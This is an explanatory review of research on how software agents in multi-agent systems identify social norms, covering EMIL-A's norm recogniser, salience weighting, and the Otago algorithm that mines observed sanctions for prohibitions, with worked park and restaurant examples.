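# How artificial agents identify the norms of a society: research in normative multi-agent systems

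## What it means for an agent to identify a norm

Norm identification is the task of working out, from evidence, which norms are in force in a group of agents. Computer scientists study it in multi-agent systems, where many programs (the agents) act alongside one another, each with its own goals. A standard example is an agent watching customers in an unfamiliar restaurant. People tip there, but one customer orders, eats, pays and heads for the door without tipping, and a waiter shouts at that customer. The agent has noted every step and can tell that a shout means displeasure, but it does not know that the waiter is objecting to something the customer failed to do, rather than something the customer did, such as paying in the wrong way or leaving too early.

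A norm is a shared expectation that an act is forbidden (a prohibition), required (an obligation) or allowed (a permission) in given circumstances, and others usually back it with their reactions. For example, customers may be expected to tip. *The Current State of Normative Agent-Based Systems* (Hollander and Wu, 2011) points out that in deontic logic, the formal logic of duties and permissions, a prohibition is an obligation not to do something. Violations of the two look different to an observer, though. When an agent breaks a prohibition, the observer can record the forbidden act before others react to it. When an agent breaks an obligation, the observer has to work out which act was missing, and there is no end to the things a customer did not do before leaving. Researchers at the University of Otago in New Zealand later built an algorithm for finding such omissions. Permissions are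 even harder to detect, because nobody reprimands a customer for doing what is allowed.

The waiter's shout is a sanction, an observable reaction of disapproval or punishment directed at an agent for something it did or failed to do. Suppose the watching agent then asks someone at the next table whether one has to tip here, and the person says yes. That answer is an endorsement, an agent's statement that an act is right, wrong or required, or its confirmation that a suspected norm holds. A society is a group of agents among whom one set of norms is in force, and a newcomer is an agent that enters a society without knowing its norms. Newcomers are common in open systems, which are multi-agent systems that agents may join and leave at any time.

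### Neighbouring problems

Research on normative multi-agent systems took up the newcomer's problem. Researchers in the field settled on a definition of such systems in March 2007, after four days of discussion at a workshop in Schloss Dagstuhl, Germany. *Introduction to the special issue on normative multiagent systems* (Boella, van der Torre and Verhagen, 2008) reports that these systems have mechanisms that let agents write down, pass on, detect, create, change, enforce and reason about norms, and notice when someone keeps or breaks one. Two years earlier, the first workshop had produced a narrower definition, built around explicitly represented norms that agents could decide to follow or, within limits, modify. That definition did not include detecting norms, which had become necessary by 2007 because, as Boella and colleagues observe, an agent in an open system can join a society whose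 norms it does not know.

Detecting a norm differs from detecting a violation, which requires already knowing the norm. A program that checks whether customers have tipped already has the tipping norm, while the newcomer in the restaurant still has to identify it.

Identifying a norm is also separate from three related problems. The problem of norm emergence is how tipping came to be expected. Normative choice, as Hollander and Wu call it, is whether an agent that knows about tipping will tip. They count the ability to break a norm knowingly among the things that distinguish normative agents from agents whose design rules violations out. The design problem is what rule the restaurant's owner ought to write. A newcomer could identify the tipping norm perfectly without knowing its history, approving of it or leaving a tip.

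The distinction between identification and emergence is the least firm of these. Work on identification mostly concerns newcomers who learn norms that others already hold. Haynes, Luck and colleagues, in *Engineering the emergence of norms*, suggest that the same methods should also detect norms that are still forming, since an agent inferring an unfamiliar norm is in much the same position whether the norm is old or new. That seems right about the reasoning, but there will be less evidence of a new norm because fewer agents enforce it.

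### Norms supplied in advance

Before about 2007, few researchers asked how an agent finds out what the norms are, because in most systems the agent was given them. The simplest way to do this was to build the norms in. Shoham and Tennenholtz (1997), in *On the emergence of social conventions*, describe this approach in their earlier work, where designers agree on social laws ahead of time, much as legislators agree on traffic laws, and the agents then operate within them. They add that this cannot always work, because the designers may not know what the society will be like, the society may change, and working out all the rules beforehand may take too much computation.

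Other designers kept the norms in a separate decision module, which agents consulted before acting. The norms constrained the module's calculations, so it never recommended an action that broke one. In still other models, a leader announced the norm and the other agents adopted it.

The most developed version of this approach was the electronic institution, a software environment whose written rules govern how agents deal with one another. Esteva, Rosell and colleagues (2004), in *AMELI*, built software to run such institutions for open systems, where different people write the agents in different languages and the agents might well misbehave. Each agent that enters must communicate through a program called a "governor". If a buyer in an auction makes an invalid bid, the institution blocks it and the governor reports the failure to the buyer. In their demonstration, a buyer tried to bid for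 zero units at 18 euros, and the bid never reached the market.

A pair of rules manages each obligation. For example, when a buyer accepts an offer, one rule adds the duty to pay to the buyer's list of pending obligations, and another removes it when the buyer pays. The governor informs the agent of each change, and the agent can ask at any time which obligations are pending.

A newcomer to such a market has no norms to identify. This works well where somebody owns the place, has written down all the rules, and can route every message through a governor. A restaurant has no governor, and neither do many of the online communities that interested the researchers at Dagstuhl. When they voted on which scenarios the field should pursue next, more than half of the votes went to social settings such as virtual communities and the online world Second Life, and less than a fifth went to commercial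 settings of the kind that electronic institutions serve. Boella and colleagues expected participants in virtual worlds to end up making their own norms, which no specification file lists, even where the designers had imposed some.

### Learning what pays

In one line of research before 2007, agents did arrive at conventions on their own. In the models of Shoham and Tennenholtz, a social law restricts the actions open to the agents, and a convention is a social law that leaves them just one. Their main example is a coordination game in which two agents meet and each picks one of two actions, say driving on the left or on the right. If they pick the same action, each gets 1; if they pick differently, each gets −1. Without a convention, an agent can guarantee itself only −1. Either convention raises that guarantee to 1, and in this sense both are rational.

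Shoham and Tennenholtz studied agents that must settle on a side of the road to drive on without being told which. The agents meet at random, repeatedly, and each follows a rule called highest cumulative reward. It adds up what each action has earned in the encounters it remembers, then takes the action with the larger total. Suppose an agent earns 1 when it drives on the same side as the other driver and −1 when it doesn't. It has driven on the left three times, meeting one left-hand driver and two right-hand drivers, for a total of 1 − 1 − 1 = −1. It has driven on the right twice, meeting right-hand drivers both times, for a total of 1 + 1 = 2, so it drives on the right next. All the agents adjust this way at the same time. Shoham and Tennenholtz proved that for a certain class of games this process always ends in a rational convention, and they used simulations to study how fast it gets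 there.

This is a result about coordination, but it does not help the newcomer much, because an agent that follows the rule learns only from its own rewards. When the waiter shouts at somebody else, the watching agent's rewards do not change, so it learns nothing. If the waiter shouts at the agent itself, it learns something only if the designer has decided that an agent loses points when shouted at, and then it learns that leaving without a tip lowers its score. It might lose one point for a collision and one for a reprimand, and it could not tell them apart. The agent does not represent the fact that others expect something of it.

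The games were also very small. Andrighetto, Cranefield and colleagues (2013) complain in *(Social) Norms and Agent-Based Simulation* that agents in most models of norm emergence choose between a couple of actions, such as cooperating and defecting. With two actions, there is little doubt about which one a sanction was for, whereas working that out is most of the difficulty in the restaurant.

### Why a habit is not a norm

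According to Haynes and colleagues, most researchers who study conventions consider one established once 90% of the agents behave the same way, though some require 100%. The same test is not enough to identify a norm, because nearly all agents may do something without being required to do it.

A convention, in the usual sense, describes only what agents do, while a norm concerns what they ought to do. According to Haynes and colleagues, someone who departs from a convention suffers only the natural consequences of acting differently, while someone who violates a norm also risks punishment by others. For example, every customer in a restaurant may order a hot meal because they like hot meals or because it is cold outside, but no one will mind if a newcomer orders a salad. Hollander and Wu therefore require a normative agent to be able to infer the norms of others without mistaking their individual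 rules and constraints for norms.

Counting can also miss a norm, because a norm can be in force while many agents break it. Hollander and Wu call such agents deviant and note that they may belong to a deviant subculture. If half the customers leave without tipping and the waiters shout at them for it, the obligation to tip still exists, but an agent that only counted how often customers tip would not find it.

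Researchers disagree about how much compliance a norm needs. Haynes and colleagues quote the political scientist Robert Axelrod, who measures a norm's existence by how regularly people follow it and how often others punish those they catch departing from it. On this view, norms come in degrees, and a rule that everybody ignores is hardly a norm. Haynes and colleagues also report the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's definition, which requires a large majority of the group to expect most members to comply. Hollander and Wu require only that a majority consider the rule valid, and they let the size of that majority depend on the problem. These definitions lead to different conclusions in odd cases, such as a rule that everyone believes in and nobody enforces, but they all require more than a record of what agents did.

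A habit can also become a norm. If a society values conformity, its members may begin to punish those who stand out, which makes the usual behavior required. An observer who watches only the compliant majority cannot see this change.

### Sanctions, endorsements and conduct

The newcomer can learn what others expect only from indirect evidence. Haynes and colleagues give the example of a park where nobody may walk on the grass. A visitor may be punished for stepping on the grass or see someone else punished, and in both cases the evidence is a sanction. The visitor may also read a sign that forbids walking on the grass, which amounts to an endorsement of the norm by whoever runs the park. Or the visitor may notice that everyone keeps to the paths, in which case the evidence is other people's conduct.

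Sanctions are the most direct sign that someone disapproves of an action, and several of the algorithms start from them. But a sanction rarely comes with a reason, as the restaurant example shows. Haynes and colleagues list further obstacles. The sanction may come long after the offence, with many other events in between. A newcomer may fail to recognise it, since some sanctions, such as a raised eyebrow, are clear only to people who know the local conventions. Violations may also be rare, so a newcomer can wait a long time before seeing anyone punished.

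Someone who punishes another person may just be in a bad mood rather than enforcing a norm. Andrighetto and colleagues use the word "sanction" only for a punishment that also signals to the offender, and anyone watching, that the act broke a norm; mere punishment only makes the offender worse off. The distinction is useful, but the two often overlap in practice, and an observer who does not yet know the norm will have trouble telling them apart.

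An endorsement can supply the missing reason, but the newcomer has to trust the speaker. Andrighetto and colleagues single out lying as an unsolved problem for agents that learn by communicating. Even an honest speaker may be wrong, or may disagree with other members about how far the norm extends. Sometimes nobody will want to answer. Boella and colleagues cite the online town of Alphaville, where many players grew suspicious of newcomers in general after troublemakers repeatedly used throwaway characters to run scams. Asking also works better once the newcomer has some idea what to ask about. A restaurant customer can get a short answer to "Do I have to tip?", but asking "What are the norms here?" could produce an open-ended list of mostly irrelevant norms.

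Behaviour is the most plentiful evidence of norms, and it is available even when nobody breaks one. Haynes and colleagues suggest that if five roads connect two towns and travellers consistently avoid one of them, a norm may prohibit using that road. The road might instead be flooded, so to infer a norm, an observer must know where the travellers were going, what alternatives they had, and whether they had private reasons for their choice. The observer must also be able to see the travellers, which privacy or security rules may prevent.

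Because each source has different weaknesses, an agent can benefit from combining them. It can suspect a norm after a sanction, narrow down what the norm is by watching how others behave, and confirm it by asking a bystander, if the bystander is honest. Few early frameworks combined the sources in this way. In 2013, Andrighetto and colleagues could name only two that learned by doing, observing and communicating. These were EMIL-A, a cognitive design for norm-recognising agents, and the framework from Otago.

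### Whose norms?

The restaurant example has so far assumed one set of norms and one set of people who enforce them, but agents in open systems move between places with different norms. Customers are expected to tip in the United States but not in New Zealand. An agent that eats in both countries and pools its observations will conclude that tipping is an obligation that waiters enforce about half the time. This conclusion is wrong for both countries, even though each observation is accurate.

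Several societies can also overlap in one place. Hollander and Wu note that a large population often divides into smaller ones, some of which reject the common norm or have norms of their own. Many army officers once fought duels, although the law forbade it, because their fellow officers considered duelling an obligation of honour. A new officer would have found good evidence for both norms. Andrighetto and colleagues imagine a male full professor who takes a college class taught by a female assistant professor, who is also his niece or wife and comes from a different culture. The norms of the classroom, the university hierarchy, the family and each culture all bear on how he should behave towards her, and he cannot learn which should prevail by observing any one of these groups more.

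A newcomer therefore has to work out both what the local norms are and which society's norms currently apply to it. Answering one of these questions well may not help it answer the other.

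## Recognising norms from what agents say and do (2007–2013)

One of the earliest detailed designs for an agent that identifies norms came from EMIL, a three-year project funded by the European Commission and run by six partners in Italy, Germany, Britain and Hungary. Andrighetto, Conte and Turrini described the plan in *Emergence In the Loop*, in the proceedings of the 2007 Dagstuhl workshop. They wanted to explain how a society acquires new norms. Their case was the open-source software community, which had so many licences that developers were unsure of their rights when they combined code, and where somebody had to get new standards accepted.

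### Norms as behaviour and as belief

Models of norm emergence usually covered only how interactions between agents produce a common pattern of behaviour. *Emergence In the Loop* adds the pattern's effect on the agents, known as "immergence". Agents form a belief from the pattern about what must be done, and that belief then changes how they behave. In a program, the belief is an entry in memory recording that an act is forbidden, required or allowed for a given set of agents in a given context.

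On the EMIL view, tipping that spreads through a town is a norm only once customers believe that one must tip, and tip at least partly because of that belief. *Normal = Normative?* (Andrighetto, Campennì and colleagues, 2009) defines norms as behaviours that spread "to the extent that and because" the corresponding commands and beliefs spread. A simulation can test this causal claim by giving some agents the ability to form such beliefs and withholding it from others. The journal version of the paper criticises most simulations for treating conformity as thoughtless imitation.

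*How Social Norms Can Make the World More Regular and Better* (Cecconi, Andrighetto and Conte, 2013) cites a six-year study at the University of Virginia, in which researchers corrected students' mistaken ideas about drinking on campus and the harm that students suffered from alcohol fell sharply. So beliefs about a group can apparently change behaviour in it. But the students were told only what their fellow students did, so the study is weak support for the more specific claim that behaviour spreads through beliefs about what one must do.

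According to *Emergence In the Loop*, an agent must believe both that a norm exists and that it applies to the agent itself (a "belief of concern"). A norm for waiters, for instance, does not bind customers. Believing that somebody wants a thing done is not enough. If a robber orders a customer to hand over a wallet, the customer has a good reason to obey but has not encountered a norm. The paper left open what distinguishes the source of a norm from a private person giving orders, and called this a crucial question for the project.

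### Inside the recogniser

Andrighetto, Campenni and colleagues (2007), in *On the Immergence of Norms*, presented EMIL-A, the architecture that grew out of this thinking, and Cecconi and colleagues later described it in detail. It has three modules that run in sequence. Norm recognition turns observations and messages into beliefs that a norm exists. In norm adoption, the agent makes compliance a goal if it expects compliance to help with goals it already has. In norm compliance, it acts on that goal unless a more important goal conflicts with it. For their 2013 simulations, Cecconi and colleagues built only the recogniser and used its output to drive the agents' decisions.

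Every input to the recogniser has four parts: its source (the agent that acted or spoke), the action it concerns, its type, and the observer that received it. The type determines how the input is processed next.

| Type of input | Example | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Deontic ("must", "must not", "may") | "You must answer when asked" | Creates a candidate norm |
| Valuation | "It is impolite not to answer when asked" | Creates a candidate norm |
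| Assertion | "When asked, Paul answers" | Supports an existing candidate |
| Request | "Could you answer when asked?" | Supports an existing candidate |
| Behaviour | Paul answers a question | Supports an existing candidate and counts towards its acceptance |

For example, an agent has just joined a discussion group, and a member called Maria tells it, "You must answer when asked." The recogniser records Maria as the source, answering when asked as the action, "deontic" as the type and the newcomer as the observer. It then checks the normative board, a long-term memory of the norms the agent already accepts. If the norm were there, the message would only change the agent's estimate of how active the norm is. Here, the board has no such entry.

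Because the message is a deontic, it goes straight to the second of two layers of working memory, where it creates the candidate norm "One must answer when asked." The agent does not believe this yet, but it now pays attention to answering. When Paul answers a question, the first layer stores the event, as it does somebody's remark that Paul answers or a polite request to do the same.

The candidate norm becomes a belief once the share of agents that comply passes a threshold. Suppose the designer sets the threshold at 70% and the newcomer watches ten members being asked a question. If eight answer, the norm moves to the normative board, but if only five do, it remains a candidate. The recogniser drops the candidate if the newcomer sees no further answering within a fixed time.

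The recogniser adds a norm to the board only when both what agents say and what they do support it. Maria might be voicing a private wish or repeating a rule that the group gave up years ago, and the newcomer finds out by watching what the others do. If everyone orders hot meals simply because they like them, the recogniser would mistake this for an obligation only if someone also said that one must order them.

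This protection can also make the recogniser miss real norms. If half the customers in a restaurant leave without tipping, a recogniser with a threshold above one half will miss the obligation to tip, however many people state it. Norms for rare occasions can also be missed. An agent may hear that one must take the stairs when the fire alarm sounds, but the candidate norm will expire long before there is a fire. Prohibitions are hard to recognise too, because people comply with them by not doing something, and it is unclear what the recogniser should count. The examples that Cecconi and colleagues work through are all obligations.

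The waiter's shout would not help this agent much, because EMIL-A classes a reaction as behaviour, and behaviour cannot create a candidate norm. To create one, the waiter would have to tell the customer that tipping is required.

In the worked example, the recogniser also stored Maria's "you" as "one", though she may have meant only new members, or only this newcomer. The stored belief is supposed to specify a set of agents, but none of the four parts of the input records which set the speaker meant, or in which society the remark was made. The robber is a problem for the same reason. "You must hand over your wallet" is a deontic, and if the newcomer sees every victim comply, the threshold will not prevent it from accepting a norm of handing over wallets.

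### Recognisers against imitators

Andrighetto and Cecconi (2010), in *The Complex Loop of Norm Emergence*, tested the value of recognition by comparing two simulated populations. Agents in one had the norm recogniser, while those in the other, called "social conformers", only imitated others. When agents moved between social settings, the recognisers could settle stably on a single behaviour, but the imitators could not.

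A likely reason is that imitators start copying their new neighbours whenever they move, so every arrival and departure can tip the local majority, whereas recognisers keep their beliefs when they move. This fits the EMIL claim, but the two populations differed in more than the ability to tell a norm from a habit. Recognisers also prescribe behaviour to one another and remember which norms they have accepted, so imitators with a long memory might have settled down too.

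The result is also less of a success for a newcomer than it looks, because convergence is evidence about how norms emerge rather than about how well agents identify them. Converging on one behaviour across all settings is good if the settings ought to share a norm. But if one setting requires tipping and the next doesn't, an agent that imitates the locals would get by in both, while an agent that keeps its earlier belief would be wrong in one of them.

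In one experiment in *Normal = Normative?*, a barrier suddenly stopped agents from moving among social settings. The barrier made it easier for new norms to arise. Agents with the recogniser formed new normative beliefs regardless of which actions were most frequent.

This need not contradict the rule that conduct must confirm a candidate, because an action can pass a threshold without being the most common one. The barrier probably helps because the agents behind it keep meeting one another, so the same few agents hear a prescription and then see each other follow it before the candidate expires. If so, the experiment supports the EMIL claim better than the contest with the imitators does. Agents that copy the majority cannot favour an action that most agents are not performing, whereas a stated prescription can draw attention to it.

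This result is still about where norms come from. Two groups separated by a barrier may well end up with different norms, and the newcomer's problem of identifying unfamiliar norms begins when an agent crosses from one group to the other. *Hunting for norms in unpredictable societies* (Campenni, Andrighetto and colleagues, 2013) compared "norm-detectives" with agents that followed the majority, and examined whether a fragmented population could still converge when cultural or material obstacles kept beliefs and behaviour from spreading.

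### The three-coloured world

Cecconi and colleagues ran a different test, in which agents move about a grid and paint the cell they are on red, black or grey. Some agents cannot recognise norms, some can but have no active norm yet, and some can and already have active norms. Each agent chooses among its goals with certain probabilities. It may try to interfere as little as possible with the colours already around it, or to use the same colour as its neighbours. An agent with an active norm may also follow its most salient norm about which colour to use.

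The agent calculates interference by counting the coloured cells within its field of view:

- painting red costs 2 for each black cell and 0.75 for each grey one;
- painting black costs 2 for each red cell and 0.75 for each grey one;
- painting grey costs 0.75 for each red or black cell.

Red and black clash with a weight of 2, while grey is a sort of compromise that clashes with either at only 0.75. If an agent sees four red cells, two black and one grey, the total clash is 4.75 for red (2 × 2 + 0.75), 8.75 for black (4 × 2 + 0.75) and 4.5 for grey (6 × 0.75). Normative agents can also send messages such as "You must use grey when colouring the world", or the same message with red or black.

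Cecconi and colleagues varied the share of normative agents and averaged thirty runs for each condition. Without normative agents, the whole world always ended up in one colour, which could be red, black or grey. With normative agents, more cells ended up grey, and the world often kept two colours, one of which was always grey. The number of two-colour endings rose linearly with the share of normative agents.

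The agents with norms made the world less uniform. Cecconi and colleagues find this interesting because a norm that only coordinates behaviour should produce uniformity. The result shows that agents with the recogniser produce a different kind of pattern from agents that only imitate and avoid interference.

By the model's formula, an agent causes no interference in a world painted entirely red, entirely black or entirely grey. In a world with two colours, there is some interference wherever an agent can see both. Grey is therefore preferable only for reasons outside the model, as Cecconi and colleagues say. For example, grey might stand for conduct that reduces conflict between groups or does less damage to the environment.

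The design also makes it hard to say what caused the change. Normative agents differ from the rest both in recognising norms and in sending prescriptions, so adding more of them also adds more messages about colours. A fairer test of recognition would expose both kinds of agent to the same messages. The design also can't test whether a newcomer identifies an existing norm correctly, because no norm about colours is in force at the start.

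### Salience

In the three-coloured world, an agent may hold several norms about colours, and it follows the most salient one. Salience is a running measure of how active a norm is within a group and in a given context. The normative board ranks its entries by salience.

In an early version of EMIL-A, salience could only rise, as the agent stored more instances of the same belief. Some norms became so salient that they interfered too much with the agents' decisions, and the designers planned to let the salience of inactive norms fall. A later extension of the architecture, EMIL-I-A, lets it move in both directions between 0 and 1. The agent weighs up what it has seen and done:

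| What the agent registers | Weight |
|---|---|
| Its own compliance or violation | +0.99 or −0.99 |
| Neighbours complying | +0.33 |
| Neighbours violating the norm unpunished | −0.66 |
| Punishment that only imposes a cost | +0.33 |
| Punishment with a message that a norm has been broken | +0.99 |
| Somebody explicitly invoking the norm | +0.99 |

The designers took the values and their order from psychological research on littering. For most cues, the agent uses a proportion, such as the share of its neighbours that comply, so a crowded neighbourhood does not automatically produce high salience. A punishment with an explanation has three times the weight of one without.

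The "I" in EMIL-I-A stands for "internalizer". At first the agent weighs the costs and benefits each time it decides whether to comply. Once a norm's salience has reached 1 and the agent has made the same decision ten times in a row, it stops calculating and complies automatically. It still monitors salience, and it goes back to deliberating if the norm's salience falls to 0 and a rival norm for the same situation has become more salient.

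The designers tested this in a simulated market in which agents share computing services. One possible norm required agents always to share, and another required them to share only while they had the capacity to provide good service. Internalizers cooperated more than purely self-interested agents and adapted better when conditions changed. This is evidence that agents benefit from tracking norms and sticking to them, but it is little evidence of how well they recognise norms, since the designers had specified both in advance.

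Salience can also settle conflicts between norms. If a driver waiting at a red light hears an ambulance behind, and "clear the road for an ambulance" is the more salient norm at that moment, the driver moves. The same measure might also be used to decide which society's norms apply. An agent that flies from the United States to New Zealand would see people leave restaurants without tipping and waiters not complaining, and the salience of the tipping norm would gradually fall.

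But EMIL-I-A keeps only one current salience value for each norm, not one for each society. An agent that moved between societies would be slow to notice the change. After a long enough stay in New Zealand, it would arrive in the United States with a low salience value for a norm that had been in force there all along. Other research produced agents that keep separate records for each society.

### Norms that nobody puts into words

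The most serious limitation of EMIL-A is that it cannot detect a possible norm until somebody states it. Haynes and colleagues observe that social norms are often not explicit and may appear only as patterns of behaviour. A newcomer with this recogniser could stay in a society with such norms indefinitely without accepting any of them.

The EMIL researchers accepted that a recogniser would ignore patterns of behaviour that nobody had prescribed, because they considered such patterns regularities rather than norms. *The Immergence of Norms in Agent Worlds* (Conte, Andrighetto and Campennì, 2009) defines norms as "recognized, represented and reasoned upon prescriptive commands", and a command needs someone to issue it. *Emergence In the Loop* argues that a new norm always involves somebody's will to introduce and spread it, and that norms work properly only when people acknowledge them as norms.

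That is a reasonable position on new norms, which need advocates. The open-source developers who wanted fewer licences, for example, had to argue their case. It is less convincing for old norms, because people who all share an expectation seldom have reason to mention it. Cecconi and colleagues themselves write that social norms pass between people "only orally or behaviourally". If some norms pass through behaviour alone, their recogniser will miss them. Members will often explain a norm when a newcomer breaks it, but they may also signal the breach with only a raised eyebrow, which EMIL-A cannot use on its own.

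Even when people do speak, each utterance has to be classified before an agent can use it. In the simulations, the form of a message settles its type, but ordinary remarks are often ambiguous. "People don't do that here" is grammatically an assertion, and a recogniser that classified it as one would not create a candidate norm, though most human newcomers would infer one. "Could you answer when asked?" may be a request for a favour or a reprimand, depending on the tone. EMIL-A needs the classification before it can process a remark, and for many remarks the classification depends on already knowing the norm. The Otago researchers avoided this difficulty by starting from sanctions, which an agent can notice without understanding language.

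## Finding prohibitions from observed sanctions (2009–2013)

The Otago researchers, Bastin Tony Roy Savarimuthu, Stephen Cranefield, Maryam Purvis and Martin Purvis, designed an agent that can suspect a norm before anyone has stated it. When the agent sees one agent reprimand another, it looks back at what the reprimanded agent had been doing. Over many reprimands, it works out which acts tend to come before them. In the researchers' example, agents in a virtual park walk around, eat when hungry and sometimes drop rubbish. A few agents dislike litter and yell or shake their heads at those who drop it. A newcomer who sees the yelling has to work out what prompted it.

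The design went through three versions. Savarimuthu, Cranefield and colleagues published the first in 2009, in *Internal agent architecture for norm identification*. Their 2010 paper, *Norm Identification in Multi-agent Societies*, gave the agent a data-mining algorithm called Candidate Norm Inference. The 2013 journal version, *Identifying prohibition norms in agent societies*, revised the algorithm and renamed it Prohibition Norm Identification.

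### What the agent stores

The agent has four stores. The belief base holds every event the agent observes. For example, "do(2, litter, A)" records that the second event was agent A littering. The special events base holds only sanctions, such as "do(5, sanction, B, A)", which means that B sanctioned A. The third store holds the agent's personal norms, which are values that others may not share. The fourth holds group norms, which the agent has inferred from what happens around it.

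Agents sanction others based on personal norms. An agent that objects to littering may yell at a litterer even if nobody else in the park minds, and an observer will treat the yelling as possible evidence of a group norm. The observer first checks whether a norm it already holds would explain the sanction. If none does, it can look for a new norm immediately or wait until it has seen more sanctions. It also rechecks its group norms from time to time and deletes any that sanctions no longer support.

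### Finding events that go together

The agent searches its records using association rule mining, a family of methods for finding things that tend to occur together in large datasets. For example, a shop might learn from its receipts that 80% of customers who buy nappies also buy beer.

The Otago researchers adapted WINEPI, an algorithm that looks for patterns in sequences of events. Mannila, Toivonen and Verkamo (1997) developed it in *Discovery of Frequent Episodes in Event Sequences* for telephone networks that produced thousands of alarms a day, with hundreds of types of alarm. WINEPI slides a window of fixed width along the record and calculates the share of windows in which each combination of events occurs. Suppose alarms A and B occur together in 4.2% of all windows, and C follows them in 4.0% of all windows. An operator who sees A and B can expect C about 95% of the time (4.0 /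 4.2).

To avoid counting every possible combination, WINEPI first finds the frequent single events, builds pairs from them, and then builds longer combinations from the frequent pairs. It misses no frequent combination, because a combination can never be more frequent than its parts. In a park with three possible acts, there are only 39 sequences of up to three acts (3 + 9 + 27), so a program could count them all, but with 24 possible acts there are 14,424.

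### Ten sanctions in a park

The 2010 paper works through an example in which an observer has seen ten sanctions. For each one, it cuts out the last three things that the sanctioned agent did beforehand. The result is ten short episodes, several of them identical:

| Acts before the sanction | Number of episodes | After pruning |
|---|---|---|
| eat, litter, move | 2 | eat, litter |
| litter, eat, litter | 2 | litter, eat, litter |
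| move, eat, litter | 2 | eat, litter |
| eat, litter, eat | 3 | eat, litter, eat |
| eat, eat, litter | 1 | eat, eat, litter |

The next step is pruning. Agents in the park spend most of their time moving, so moving will come before many sanctions whatever the sanctions are for. The agent therefore calculates each act's share of all the events in its record and removes any act whose share reaches a set limit, here 50%. In the example, this removes moving.

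Then the agent counts. Eating and littering each occur in all ten episodes. From these two acts it builds four pairs, and from the pairs that pass the threshold it builds two triples:

| Sequence | Share of episodes | Kept at 50% | Kept at 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| eat | 100% | yes | yes |
| litter | 100% | yes | yes |
| eat, litter | 100% | yes | yes |
| litter, eat | 50% | yes | no |
| eat, eat | 10% | no | no |
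| litter, litter | 0% | no | no |
| eat, litter, eat | 30% | no | no |
| litter, eat, litter | 20% | no | no |

With a threshold of 50%, the agent has four candidate norms: prohibitions on eating, on littering, on eating and then littering, and on littering and then eating. At 100%, it drops the last of these.

Pruning is a rough way to remove background activity, and it can also remove a forbidden act. In a library where visitors spend most of their time chatting, the agent would discard talking before considering why the librarian was shushing people. The 2013 version drops pruning and uses only the threshold. In the park example, moving occurs in four of the ten episodes, so it becomes a candidate at a threshold of 25% but not at 50%.

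### Order and repetition

Some mining algorithms treat "eat, litter" and "litter, eat" as the same combination. Finding norms requires distinguishing them, because an act may be acceptable before another act and forbidden after it. Savarimuthu and colleagues point out that repetition also matters, since a park might tolerate an agent that litters once and punish one that litters twice. In an example from the 2013 version that involves both order and repetition, an auction house bars anyone who has won three items of one type in a row from bidding for a fourth. An agent that looks back only three events could not find this norm, because it takes at least four events to break it.

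The Otago researchers say they modified WINEPI to allow repeated acts. According to them, the original could combine the single acts "eat" and "litter" into "eat, litter" and "litter, eat", but not into "eat, eat" or "litter, litter". This seems to be a misreading, since Mannila and colleagues allow an event type to occur more than once in a combination and supply an extra line of code for excluding repeats.

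A more important difference is that WINEPI allows other events between the members of a sequence, whereas the Otago figures count only acts that directly follow one another. If the agent allowed gaps, "eat, eat" would rise from 10% to 40% of the episodes and "litter, litter" from 0% to 20%. An agent testing whether a second offence is the problem should allow gaps, because offenders usually do something else in between.

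WINEPI also differs in examining windows along the whole record, while the Otago agent examines only the moments before a sanction. The agent therefore has much less to count, but it discards evidence it needs.

### Eating or littering?

Savarimuthu and colleagues tested the algorithm in a simulated park with 100 agents. Fifty never littered, 46 did, and the remaining four did not litter themselves and punished some of those who did. The 2013 version repeated the test with the same mix of agents. Each paper reports the candidate norms that one particular agent found:

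| Threshold | 2010 version | 2013 version |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | eat; litter; eat–litter; litter–eat; eat–eat; litter–eat–litter; eat–eat–eat | eat; litter; eat–litter; litter–eat; eat–eat; litter–eat–litter; eat–eat–litter |
| 50% | eat; litter; eat–litter | eat; litter; eat–litter; litter–eat; litter–eat–litter |
| 100% | eat | eat; litter; eat–litter |

In the 2010 run, stricter thresholds reduced the candidates from seven to three and then to one, which was eating. The strictest threshold had eliminated littering, the only act the punishers punished.

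The reason is that agents get litter by eating. In the 2009 simulation, an agent could litter only if it had just eaten, and then it did so half the time. If the later simulations kept this rule, as seems likely, every litterer had recently eaten, so eating preceded each sanction as reliably as littering did. In the 2010 run, littering preceded only half of the sanctions, even though the punishers punished nothing else, and the paper does not explain why. Observers could see only part of the park, so this observer may have missed some of the littering.

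A higher threshold selects the acts that most regularly accompany sanctions, which are not necessarily the acts that cause them, so it is not a stricter standard of proof. It can also eliminate a real norm when a society has more than one. If the punishers in a park direct half their sanctions at littering and half at loud music, each act may precede only about half of the sanctions, and at a threshold of 100% the agent could miss both norms. To save computation, the designers nevertheless had the agent raise its threshold by five percentage points at a time while the norms it found stayed the same. In the 2010 run, a single such step up from 50% would have removed littering from the list.

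The agent could do better by also considering what goes unpunished. Suppose it watches 200 meals, 100 of which are followed by littering, and sees ten sanctions. The Otago algorithm measures only how often an act came before a sanction. Eating and littering both precede all ten sanctions, so it cannot distinguish between them, and it ignores the 100 meals without litter. Including those meals would clearly implicate littering, because sanctions follow 10% of the meals with litter and none of the meals without it. WINEPI's rules already use this kind of measure, the chance of a later event given an earlier one.

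If nobody in the park ever litters without having eaten, even that comparison would not show whether the norm forbids all littering or only littering after a meal, however long the agent watched.

The 2009 version had no mining algorithm and ranked sequences with a tree of conditional probabilities. It also had a component that tracked whatever preceded every sanction, including acts that were not themselves prohibited. An agent that knew littering was the offence would still watch for eating, as a warning that a sanction might be coming.

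### Asking a neighbour

The agent separates norms from coincidences by going down its list of candidates and asking a nearby agent whether each one is a norm of the society. In the worked example, it would learn first that eating is fine and then that littering is prohibited. It would store the prohibition on littering as an identified norm and continue down the list, in case the park has a second norm.

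This endorsement corrects the mining only if the right candidate is on the list. An agent with the seven candidates from the 2010 run would find littering after a few questions. At a threshold of 100%, only eating is left on the list, so the agent would learn that eating is allowed and have no other candidates to ask about. Since asking takes little effort, the agent should probably keep its threshold low and accept a longer list.

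The wording of a candidate can also lead the agent to store a prohibition that is too narrow. If the agent asks about "eat, litter", the neighbour may say yes because littering is part of it, and the agent may then drop rubbish that it picked up without eating. As a partial remedy, the agent in the 2009 version asked about the parts of any sequence the neighbour rejected.

The researchers compared a rule under which only punishers could confirm a norm with one under which any agent that already held the norm could do so. In a sample run reported in the 2013 version, all the agents had identified the norm by iteration 91 under the first rule and by iteration 7 under the second. Only four agents in a hundred were punishers, and at the start nobody else knew the norm, so under either rule a randomly chosen neighbour could rarely confirm it. That remained so under the first rule, but under the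 second, each agent that learned the norm could confirm it to others, and soon most neighbours could.

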